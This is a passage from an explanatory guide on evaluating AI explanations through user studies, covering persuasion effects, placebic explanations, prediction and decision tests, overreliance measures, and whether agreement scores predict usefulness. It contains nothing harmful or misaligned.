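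Averaging can also hide preferences that reverse from one scenario to another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared full explanations with contrastive ones, which focus on the difference between what happened and an alternative (the foil). People preferred the contrastive explanations in two of six scenarios, preferred the full ones in two others, and split into two camps in another. Evaluators should therefore check preferences for each item before averaging them.

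### Explanations that change the judge's mind

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how far an argument can shift people's opinion of an answer. They took 100 everyday questions from two datasets, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and paired each question with its correct answer and with one wrong answer. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, wrote one argument for and one against each answer. They chose this model because its arguments won a small preference study. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom", the correct answer, is that bedrooms are private and quiet, and the argument against it is that many people share theirs.

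Participants read the argument for an answer, the argument against it, or both, and rated the answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer in each condition, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those in an earlier study, where people saw no arguments.

| Arguments shown | Correct answers, Social IQA | Correct answers, CommonsenseQA | Wrong answers, Social IQA | Wrong answers, CommonsenseQA |
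|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | −0.65 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by almost half a point, but correct answers got lower ratings when people had read an argument for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. Or the new participants may have avoided the ends of the scale more than the earlier ones did. Comparing only the new ratings removes that problem, and the effect is still large: answers scored between 0.6 and 1.1 points higher with an argument for them than with an argument against them. The length of the arguments made almost no difference, so length doesn't sway people in every setting.

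The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers matters most to an evaluator. Without arguments, people rated correct answers 1.8 points above wrong ones on Social IQA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. With supporting arguments, the gap was just over one point on both. A system's explanation is usually a supporting argument for its answer, so a judge who reads both and rates the answer as correct may partly be reporting how persuasive the explanation was.

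As with annotators, the simplest protection is to record the judge's own answer first. The evaluator should also include cases where the system was wrong and report the ratings for them separately. A random subset of judges can rate the answers without explanations to measure how much the explanations shift the ratings.

### Users who feel helped

In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues asked people whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI made a recommendation, which was wrong for a quarter of the plates. Sixty-five participants saw two styles of explanation, a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and four plates it considered similar. Most preferred the ingredient lists (63%) and found them more helpful (68%). When the AI was right, participants did about equally well with either style. When it was wrong, they answered correctly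 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the similar plates.

The preference also depended on the task. Another 183 people had to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own, and 62% of them preferred the similar plates.

Later studies have found similar gaps between how people feel and how they perform:

- In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), counterfactual explanations improved people's performance but got the lowest satisfaction ratings of the styles tested.
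- In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised 28 people's confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.
- In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who found a model's reasoning helpful tended to believe its answer, even when it was wrong.

Some studies relate one subjective rating to another. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that model-written explanations increased perceived understanding, which accounted for an increase in perceived trust. But people can feel that they understand a system better, and trust it more, without understanding it any better.

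### The placebic study

An evaluator can test whether satisfaction depends on an explanation's content by giving some users placebic explanations, which have no informative content. The idea goes back to a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recruited 189 people online and divided them into three groups of 63. Participants chose the age at which hypothetical people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. They saw each person's marital status, age, lifespan and basic benefit amount. They had 7.5 minutes for ten practice scenarios, and after each one they saw the best ages and how far off they had been.

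One group received no explanations. The placebic group got statements such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The third group got what the researchers call actionable explanations. For the same scenario, this group read that the person would live a long time and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new scenarios without explanations, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

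| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebic group. Its errors were also 0.35 years smaller than those of the group without explanations, but this difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The actionable group did, however, earn significantly larger bonuses than both other groups.

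After the test, participants used a seven-point scale to rate their satisfaction with the practice, their satisfaction with the AI agent, and the agent's explanatory power, meaning how much its explanations had helped them understand. The group without explanations rated only the practice. The second column below, calculated from the published test statistics, shows how much higher the actionable group's average rating was than the placebic group's.

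| Rating | Difference between the groups (points) | Equivalent within half a point? | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agent | about 0.05 | yes | −0.07 |
| Explanatory power | about 0.4 | not shown | −0.32 |
| Satisfaction with the practice | about 0.3 | not shown | −0.39 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the groups' ratings may still differ, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference as large as a chosen margin, here half a point. The data narrowly rule out a difference that large for satisfaction with the agent (*p* = 0.048). For explanatory power, the true difference could be zero or nearly a full point.

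So the researchers' summary that people found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying holds only for satisfaction with the agent. Two of the three statements in that rating were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration with it. Participants may well have noticed that the placebic explanations taught them less and still enjoyed the agent as much.

The researchers also report that the placebic group and the group without explanations had equivalent errors, within a margin of half a year. That margin is generous, since it exceeds the 0.35 years by which the actionable group beat the group without explanations.

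The negative correlations mean that people with smaller errors gave higher ratings. For satisfaction with the agent, the correlation is too weak to distinguish from zero, so that rating provides almost no information about who learned the task. Ratings of explanatory power correlate more strongly with error, but they account for only about 10% of its variation. Even this correlation may exist because performance influenced the ratings. Participants saw their errors after each test scenario and rated the explanations at the end, so those who had done well may have given the explanations some of the credit.

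Most participants knew little about Social Security, and Shymanski and colleagues note that experts' ratings may be more informative. The same team found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). Actionable explanations raised players' scores, but the survey ratings did not differ significantly.

A performance test shows the gap between satisfaction and learning, and a placebic group, which receives explanations with no useful information, helps explain it. If this group is as satisfied as the group with real explanations, satisfaction probably doesn't depend on the explanations' content.

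### What preferences are good for

Asking people which explanations they prefer is a quick way to find ones that have no chance of helping. A few reviewers could reject "feature 37 = 0.83" in a minute, and the judges in the GPT-3 study easily recognised the weakness of CoS-E. It would be wasteful to run a user study on explanations that people can't read or that answer a different question.

Ratings also sometimes match how useful explanations are. In the study of food plates, participants rated the AI as more helpful when it gave explanations than when it gave only recommendations, and they were also more accurate with explanations (74% against 68%). The ratings were misleading only when participants compared the two styles of explanation. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) found that people gave higher ratings to explanations that led other models to consistent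 answers, although the comparison covered only four combinations of models.

Preferences also matter because users can ignore an explanation. Counterfactual explanations may improve performance in an experiment where participants have to look at them, but a bank reviewer who finds them tiresome will stop reading them. Buçinca and colleagues say that preference and trust may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI, and they recommend measuring both alongside performance. Once a tool is in use, recording how often people open its explanations is better than asking whether they would.

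### A worked comparison form

A form that asks only "Which explanation is better?" mixes all these influences. Wiegreffe and colleagues separated some of them with a two-part form. Judges first rated an explanation's grammar and truth without seeing the question, then saw the question and rated whether the explanation was informative, relevant and acceptable.

The form below adapts that idea for comparing two explanations. Showing them side by side helps because judges who see only one text may overrate it for lack of an alternative, as the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) points out. As with disputed items, the form shouldn't reveal which explanation is the human reference. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) likewise compares human and model explanations without treating the human ones as the gold standard.

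In this invented case, a bank's model has refused a £10,000 loan. The reviewer wants to know why it did not offer £5,000 instead. The file shows two missed card payments, a monthly income of £2,000, monthly repayments of £440 on the larger loan and £220 on the smaller one, and the bank's rule that repayments may not exceed 15% of income. The explanations are:

- A: "The applicant missed two card payments last year. Missed payments often mean that a borrower will struggle with new commitments, so lenders treat them as a serious warning."
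- B: "Repayment ratio 22% at 10k, 11% at 5k, cap 15%."

Judges see the file first and answer question 1 before the explanations appear.

> 1. Your own view: Would you lend £10,000, £5,000 or nothing? How sure are you, from 1 to 5?
> 2. Clarity: After one reading, could you put the explanation in your own words? Answer for A and for B.
> 3. Correctness: Does the explanation contradict anything in the file? If so, copy the line it contradicts. Answer for A and for B.
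> 4. Relevance: The question is why the model refused £10,000 rather than offering £5,000. Does the explanation give a reason that applies to £10,000 but not to £5,000? Answer for A and for B.
> 5. Overall preference: Which explanation would you rather receive: A, B, either or neither? Why?

Questions 2 to 4 ask for specific judgements rather than ratings from 1 to 5, so a general good impression is less likely to carry over from one answer to the next. Question 3 covers only the facts in the file, not whether the model used them.

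Suppose 20 judges give these answers:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 19 | 9 |
| No contradiction with the file | 20 | 20 |
| Relevant to the question | 3 | 18 |
| Preferred overall | 12 | 5 |

The other three judges chose "either" or "neither". The evaluator would have picked A on overall preference alone, but only three judges thought it answered the reviewer's question. The missed payments count against a loan of any size. B has the right content but is badly worded, so the evaluator should rewrite it: "Repayments on £10,000 would take 22% of the applicant's income, and the bank's limit is 15%. On £5,000 they would take 11%." New judges can then compare this version with A.

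One check is to have a separate group choose between A and the original B without seeing the file or the question. If this group also favours A by about 12 to 5, the first group's preference probably had more to do with wording than with the loan. The answers to question 1 provide another check. If most of the judges who chose A would have lent nothing, they may have liked A because it supported their own decision.

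## Testing whether explanations help users

An evaluator has to test whether an explanation of a refused loan helps a reviewer do her job, even if judges agree that the explanation is clear and relevant. Prediction tests measure whether explanations help people anticipate what a system or agent will do, and decision tests measure whether explanations help people make good decisions when a system advises them.

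### Running a prediction test

Suppose a bank wants its reviewers to know which applications its model will refuse.

1. Collect applications and record the model's output for each. Set some aside as test cases, including some that the model gets wrong.
2. Divide the reviewers into two groups at random. Show both groups the same practice cases with the model's outputs, and show one group the explanations too.
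3. Give both groups the test cases without outputs or explanations, and ask what the model will do.
4. Compare the groups' shares of correct predictions.

The group without explanations is the control. Reviewers can guess many outputs from the application alone, and they also learn from the practice cases, so a high score among people who saw explanations is evidence that the explanations helped only if it is higher than the control group's score.

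The test cases come without explanations because an explanation can reveal the model's output. For example, "Repayments would exceed the bank's limit" could only accompany a refusal. The test includes cases the model gets wrong because otherwise a reviewer who knows a lot about lending and nothing about the model could score perfectly by giving her own opinion.

### Running a decision test

In a decision test, the reviewers decide on the loans themselves.

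1. Choose cases with a known right answer. The model's advice should be right for some and wrong for others.
2. Divide the reviewers at random into people who get no advice, people who get advice alone, and people who get advice with explanations.
3. Ask for a decision on each case, and for the probability that it is right.
4. Score the cases with right advice and the cases with wrong advice separately.

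Comparing reviewers who get advice alone with reviewers who get explained advice isolates the effect of the explanation. A third group, who get no advice, shows whether explained advice is better than leaving people to decide by themselves. Without this group, an explanation could look useful when it had only repaired some of the harm the advice had done.

Three measures describe how people respond to advice. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that they follow, and underreliance is the share of correct advice that they reject. False trust is the share of the advice they follow that is wrong.

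In a hypothetical test, a reviewer gets advice on 20 applications, and the advice is right for ten. The table shows how she does with the advice alone and how two kinds of explanation might change her results.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% | 40% | 20% | 33% |
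| Persuasive explanations | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 60% | 80% | 0% | 44% |
| Informative explanations | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 85% | 20% | 10% | 18% |

The persuasive explanations make the reviewer less accurate, but the evaluator can see this only in the cases with wrong advice. If the evaluator had tested only the cases with right advice, these explanations would have looked best, with 100% accuracy.

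Most systems in use are right more than half the time, which changes the comparison. If the model were right 95% of the time and overreliance and underreliance stayed the same, accuracy would be 96% with the persuasive explanations and 89.5% with the informative ones. Persuading people to accept everything works well when nearly everything is right, unless the rare errors are very harmful. False trust with advice alone would also fall from 33% to below 3%, even though the reviewer behaved the same way. Evaluators should therefore publish overreliance and underreliance separately, so that readers can apply them to a system with a different error rate. The resulting estimates would still be approximate, because people who see many errors in a test may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

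When people give probabilities, the Brier score measures accuracy more finely than counting right answers. Its formula is

Brier score = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the probability a person gives to answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Suppose someone thinks a ship is heading for port A with a probability of 0.7, port B with 0.2 and port C with 0.1. If it goes to A, the score is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. If it goes to C, the score is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 1.34. Giving all three ports the same probability always scores 0.67, and being certain of the wrong port scores 2, the worst possible result.

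### Incentives and sample size

Participants in a study lose nothing if they accept bad advice, so many researchers pay a bonus for accuracy. Otherwise, people may accept or reject every answer without reading the explanation. The bonus has to depend on being right, since a bonus for agreeing with the system would itself produce overreliance. If people give probabilities, the evaluator can base the bonus on the Brier score, where lower is better and people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks one of two answers is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by reporting 70% and 0.60 by claiming to be certain.

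The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. A common rule for comparing two averages is 16/*d*² people per group, where *d* is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. A large difference of 0.7 needs about 33 people per group, and a difference of 0.4 needs 100.

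Detecting a small improvement in the percentage of right answers takes far more data. A rise from 54% to 60%, for example, takes over 1,000 independent answers per group to detect. Eight answers from one person are not fully independent, because a trusting person will probably trust the system each time. Asking each person more questions is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting more people.

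### XGR in Sokoban

Alshehri and colleagues compared XGR's explanations with annotators' answers and also tested them on users. Their first test with users again used Sokoban. Participants watched six ten-second clips of unfinished games, saw the goal recogniser's output for each, and said which goal they thought the player was pursuing. About half also received XGR's answers to "why" and "why not" questions, given in words and on an annotated picture of the last frame. Participants gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer. They received $4 for taking part and 20 cents for each correct prediction.

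After the researchers excluded inattentive people, 65 remained, 32 with explanations and 33 without. Those with explanations predicted the goals better (*p* = 0.03). The paper shows the average scores only in a chart, but the *p*-value and group sizes imply a difference of a little over half a standard deviation, assuming a two-sided test. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about one standard deviation, so explanations probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

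The 2023 paper, *Explainable Goal Recognition*, reports a weaker result, with 60 participants and a *p*-value of 0.05, from what seems to be an earlier version of the same study. It doesn't make clear whether the 60 include the 22 people excluded for finishing in under two minutes. The satisfaction ratings in the two papers are identical to two decimal places, so the samples probably overlap, and the later result shouldn't count as an independent replication.

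This test also differs from the loan example because participants could see the system's output while they answered, so they could score points by copying it whenever it was right. The published results don't separate right outputs from wrong ones, so some of the gain may have come from people trusting a correct system more. People with explanations did rate the system as more reliable (*p* = 0.03) and safer (*p* = 0.02).

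### XGR in vessel monitoring

The researchers then ran a harder test based on illegal fishing. Participants looked at maps showing a vessel's path, its possible destinations, prohibited areas and areas under surveillance. Some vessels had switched off their tracking signals. In each of eight scenarios, participants judged how likely the vessel was to be heading for each of three ports, and how likely it was that the coast guard needed to intercept it. They earned $8, plus up to $3 for good performance.

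The 280 participants whose answers counted belonged to four groups:

- 70 worked unaided.
- 69 saw the goal recogniser's predictions.
- 72 saw the predictions with XGR's supporting evidence.
- 69 saw the predictions, the evidence and counterfactuals, which described what the vessel would have done if it had been heading elsewhere.

The annotators in the earlier study had explained only Sokoban moves, so there is no agreement score for these explanations.

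The next table shows how the two kinds of explanation compared with predictions alone when participants judged the destination. The paper gives the averages only in charts.

| | Evidence alone | Evidence and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Brier score) | No gain reported | Better (*p* < 0.001) |
| Overreliance | Higher (*p* = 0.02) | No difference reported |
| Underreliance | No difference reported | Lower (*p* < 0.001) |
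| Time taken | Longer (*p* < 0.001) | Longer (*p* < 0.001) |

Supporting evidence alone made people more likely to answer incorrectly when the system was wrong. Adding counterfactuals brought this overreliance back down (*p* = 0.03 compared with evidence alone) and made people more willing to accept correct predictions. The researchers counted every wrong answer that followed a wrong prediction as overreliance, even if the participant chose a different port from the one predicted, so their measure may overstate how often people followed bad advice.

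People who saw predictions without explanations judged destinations worse than people who saw no predictions at all (*p* = 0.002), so the counterfactuals were being compared with advice that had done harm. The advantage of the full explanations over no predictions had a *p*-value of 0.1, which the researchers call marginally significant. With about 70 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so a modest benefit may well exist. But the study doesn't establish that the whole system is better than no system, which a coast guard would want to know before buying it.

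People with explanations also took longer, and those who took longer tended to be slightly more accurate. Extra time is unlikely to explain the whole benefit of counterfactuals, because people who saw only the supporting evidence also took longer without a reported gain.

The *p*-values themselves may be too optimistic. The published confidence intervals for the link between time and accuracy are about as narrow as they would be if every answer had come from a different person. If the researchers treated the accuracy data the same way, they overstated how much independent evidence they had. (The paper also says at one point that a Brier score of 1 is the best possible result, but its analysis correctly treats lower scores as better.)

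For the decision about the coast guard, the four groups' Brier scores were almost indistinguishable (*p* = 0.98). Explanations also had no clear effect on overreliance (*p* = 0.35) or underreliance (*p* = 0.50). The researchers suggest that considering prohibited areas, surveillance and lost signals together gave participants too much to take in.

Some participants used the explanations to check the system. One who saw counterfactuals noticed that the system had reported with certainty that a vessel entered a prohibited area, when the vessel had steered around it. Another, who saw only predictions, recommended intercepting a vessel because the system put the chance that it was hiding something above 50%. Such comments can suggest how explanations might help, but the scores show no overall benefit for this decision.

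Satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the difference between evidence alone and evidence with counterfactuals. People who received counterfactuals gave slightly higher ratings, for example 73.6 versus 69.2 out of 100 for understanding, but none of the four differences in ratings was statistically significant.

### Predicting a language model's answers

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth tested how well 28 volunteers could predict GPT-4's answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, which was described to them as a robot. They then predicted the robot's answer to a related question and rated their confidence. In a later phase, they also read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer before making their predictions. The explanation was for the original question, so it could not simply state the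 answer they had to predict.

People's confidence rose by more than a point on the five-point scale, but their accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. This brought accuracy to 63.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing. If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to +7 percentage points. No group went through both phases without explanations, so seeing the questions a second time could account for some of the improvement.

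The results varied with how the researchers created the related question. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% on questions made by adding background facts to the original. It rose only from 82% to 84% on questions made by changing a word such as "all" to "some", because people were already good at predicting those answers. On questions written by GPT-3.5, an older model, accuracy fell from 56% to 54%.

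Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. In one case, GPT-4 had mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap school lunches, and a participant used this to predict its answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, people had to guess. Some also abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the new answer.

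Hong and Roth describe their results for humans as "modest and uneven improvements". This is more accurate than the claim in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans", but both leave out the possibility that humans' average gain was due to chance.

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the same kind of prediction, and the claim fits these AI judges much better than it fits people. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. Some of this difference may come from how the test worked, because the AI judges had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all, and explanations may have led them to attempt more questions.

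An evaluator who had used only AI judges would have concluded that the explanations were very useful. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. That level of agreement on yes-or-no questions is too low for an AI judge to replace a human participant.

### Judging a model's answers to exam questions

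In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati ran a decision test with problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished high school, expecting them to be able to follow an explanation but not to solve most of the problems. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, and judged whether each was correct. Four were right and four were wrong. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

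The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the model's answer. The other groups also saw the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. Other language models wrote the summaries and arguments. All figures below are percentages.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust | Rated helpful |
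|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 47.3 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 41.9 | 56.5 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 43.6 | 64.0 |
| Argument in favour | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 43.9 | 83.0 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 40.9 | 72.4 |

(Some of the accuracy figures are slightly different in the paper's appendix. The appendix has 53.1% for the answer alone, which fits the acceptance rates better.)

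People were equally accurate with reasoning traces and with two-sided arguments, but they made different errors. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Those who saw two-sided arguments accepted somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If these differences are real, two-sided arguments would be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer is dangerous.

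In Palod and colleagues' own figures, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, yet they also claim that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it compared with the answer alone. People accepted wrong answers most often, at 58.0%, when they saw one-sided arguments, but they also accepted more right answers, so false trust was still lower than with the answer alone.

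The researchers used a statistical model to compare two-sided arguments with each of the other conditions. It supports these differences:

- People judged answers more accurately with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (*p* = 0.032).
- They accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided arguments than with one-sided ones (*p* = 0.017).
- They rated two-sided arguments as more helpful than summaries (*p* = 0.007) and traces (*p* < 0.001), but less helpful than one-sided arguments (*p* < 0.001).

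The differences in helpfulness are convincing, but those in accuracy and acceptance of wrong answers are tentative. In a simpler comparison of the percentages, the gain in accuracy from two-sided arguments is 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The same method doesn't rule out equal acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided and one-sided arguments. The researchers made 15 comparisons with the statistical model, so one p-value could easily fall below 0.05 by chance. They didn't use the model to compare traces directly with the answer alone. With about 200 judgements per condition, the study was also too small to detect most differences of this size.

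The helpfulness question asked whether the explanation had helped people understand how the model reached its answer. People gave the highest ratings to one-sided arguments, although a different model had written them afterwards, and the lowest to the model's own working. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. An unhelpful trace may have been a useful warning that the answer was wrong, perhaps because the model's working was more confused when it got the problem wrong.

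### Whether evidence against an output helps

The counterfactuals in the vessel study and the two-sided arguments in the exam study gave people a reason to consider another answer. Two 2025 studies of goal recognition tested this idea in other ways, with less encouraging results.

In their follow-up paper, Alshehri and colleagues tested what they call a hypothesis-driven approach, which withholds the system's prediction and gives users evidence for and against each possible goal. They tested it with 275 people on six vessel scenarios, three of which the system got wrong. One comparison group saw the system's prediction with probabilities and XGR's explanation, and another saw the same without the probabilities.

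When people judged the vessel's destination, the hypothesis-driven version reduced overreliance compared with both other versions (*p* = 0.02 and *p* < 0.001) but increased underreliance compared with both (*p* < 0.001). Both effects could have come from hiding the prediction, because people are less likely to follow advice they have to work out for themselves. To separate the effect of hiding the prediction from that of showing opposing evidence, a study would need a group that saw the prediction and the evidence on both sides.

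In the two simple scenarios, people judged destinations most accurately when they saw a prediction without probabilities. In three of the four complex scenarios, they did better with the hypothesis-driven version than with that prediction. But the hypothesis-driven version was significantly better than the version with probabilities in only one of the six scenarios. For the coast guard decision, it was better than the version without probabilities in one scenario and worse in two. Every group received an explanation, so the study can't show whether any explanation was better than none.

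Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues still showed users a prediction, but added criticism of it. Their 141 participants read about robotic rovers collecting rock and soil samples. They rated the likelihood of each of six missions from 1 to 7 before seeing the system's prediction, after seeing it, and again after reading an explanation. An "impact" explanation listed the observations that had most influenced the prediction. A "critique" added evidence for or against the prediction. In one scenario, the system favoured missions 2 and 6, but the critique showed that a rover's latest move contributed to neither, while every observation fitted missions 1 and 4.

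The critiques did not help when both predicted missions were wrong, which is when users needed help most. In these cases, among people who saw only critiques, the average rating of the correct missions stayed at 4.23 after they read them. The critiques also did not significantly lower the ratings of incorrect missions. They did help when the prediction was right, raising the rating of the correct missions from 5.09 to 5.56. In those cases, the critique contained no criticism, only one extra sentence saying that all the observations supported the predicted missions.

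People who compared the two types of explanation side by side still preferred critiques on five of six qualities, including how well they helped people judge when to trust the system. The researchers suggest that the critiques may not have been critical enough, or that the participants weren't engaged enough. Both are plausible, but it may also have been hard for people to check a claim about a rover's route and then revise their ratings of six missions.

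Together, these studies don't support a general rule that showing people evidence against an output prevents overreliance. The evidence has to be clear enough for them to see which answer it favours, and they need enough knowledge to weigh it.

### The task and what the user already knows

In the vessel study, the same people saw the same maps and explanations for both decisions, but the explanations improved only their judgments of which port a vessel was heading for, not their decisions about whether to send the coast guard. Evidence about a vessel's route bears directly on its destination, but deciding whether to send the coast guard also requires judging whether the vessel is doing anything illegal. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations may not have suited that decision. If the study had tested only destinations, XGR would have looked more useful than it was for the decision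 with the greater consequences.

Users' knowledge also matters. Before seeing each answer in the exam study, participants said whether they knew the solution. This table shows how often they then judged the answer correctly.

| | Answer alone | Reasoning trace | Arguments on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
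| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best without an explanation. They could compare the model's answer with their own, and an argument against a correct answer may have made them doubt it. Everyone else did better with a trace or with arguments on both sides. These subgroups are small, and people may have been wrong about what they knew, so the percentages are only suggestive. But the pattern fits the idea that explanations help mainly by supplying something people lack.

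An explanation can also be useless to someone who knows too little about the subject. A person who has never studied calculus can't tell a good argument about an integral from a bad one, so Palod and colleagues recruited people with some background in the subjects. Evaluators should therefore test explanations on the people who will use the system and report results separately for each level of experience.

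A user's knowledge can also affect the two tests differently. At the bank, an explanation that mentions the 15% limit on repayments could improve both a trainee's lending decisions and her predictions of what the model will do. An experienced reviewer already applies the limit, but she might learn that the model applies it too, which would improve her predictions but not her lending decisions.

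## Checking whether the agreement score predicts usefulness

User studies are slow and expensive, so an evaluator who has run one would like to rely on the agreement score for the next system. That is reasonable only if the score predicts how much explanations help. To check this, the evaluator has to calculate agreement scores for the explanations that users saw and correlate the scores with the users' results.

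### Correlating across items and across systems

The correlation across items shows whether a system's high-scoring explanations help more than its low-scoring ones, while the correlation across systems shows whether systems with higher average scores help more. One correlation can be positive when the other is negative.

In an invented study, two systems explain a bank model's loan decisions. Reviewers who see no explanations decide 70% of the cases correctly. The evaluator splits each system's explanations into two halves at the median agreement score.

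| | Average agreement (F1) | Reviewers' accuracy | Gain over no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, lower half | 0.70 | 71% | 1 point |
| System A, higher half | 0.90 | 73% | 3 points |
| System B, lower half | 0.40 | 76% | 6 points |
| System B, higher half | 0.60 | 80% | 10 points |

System A has an average agreement score of 0.80 and raises reviewers' accuracy by 2 points, while System B averages 0.50 and raises it by 8. An evaluator who chose by agreement score would pick the less useful system. This could happen if A's explanations mostly cite missed payments, which annotators choose and reviewers already notice, while B's often cite the repayment ratio, which both groups tend to overlook. Within each system, though, explanations with higher scores help reviewers more, perhaps because some of the low-scoring ones cite an irrelevant field. The score could therefore help evaluators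 find a system's weak explanations, even though it ranks the two systems wrongly.

The evaluator should correlate agreement with the gain rather than with accuracy, because some applications have an obvious reason for refusal. In those cases, the system and the annotators tend to pick that reason, and reviewers tend to decide correctly with or without help. Agreement would then correlate with accuracy even if the explanations didn't help reviewers.

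### How a real relation can disappear

A weak correlation doesn't prove that the score is useless. One common cause is noise. If reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is real rather than chance, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the user measure).

Suppose that users' true chance of judging an item correctly averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across items. If only two people judge each item, the reliability of the measured accuracy is 0.4. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.32, even if the agreement score had no noise. With 20 people per item, it would appear as about 0.47. Gains are noisier still, because the control group's accuracy is also an estimate.

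Having few systems is a bigger problem for the correlation across systems. Three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so an irrelevant score has a one-in-six chance of matching the users' ranking exactly and the same chance of reversing it. Even with ten systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The correlation also depends on the range of scores. If the true correlation is 0.6 among systems of all qualities, it falls to about 0.35 among systems whose scores vary half as much. An evaluator can widen the range by adding random explanations and the reference explanations. But the resulting correlation may show only that the score separates good explanations from random ones, so it is best to report the correlation with and without these additions.

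### An explanation without the answer

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) ran an early test of an agreement score against users' judgements in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*. They used HotpotQA, a set of 113,000 questions that each require information from two Wikipedia articles. A system receives the opening paragraphs of ten articles, answers the question, and lists the sentences that support its answer. Annotators have marked the sentences that support the correct answer, and the agreement score is the F1 between the system's list and theirs.

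One question is about the area of the desert that Ghanzi is in the middle of. The reference explanation has two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the middle of the Kalahari Desert and one giving the Kalahari's area as 900,000 km². A system correctly answered "900,000 km²", but its explanation contained the first of these sentences and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi.

One of the system's two sentences is among the two in the reference, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. But the explanation doesn't contain the number 900,000, so the user can't check the answer. If the system had cited the sentence with the Kalahari's area and the same irrelevant one, F1 would still have been 0.5, but the user could have confirmed the number.

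F1 also penalises explanations that help users spot a wrong answer. Suppose the system confused two deserts, answered with the area of the Namib, and cited the sentence about the Namib. A user would see the mistake immediately. But annotators explained only the correct answer, so the explanation would score 0, as would the answer.

### Two scores without a reference

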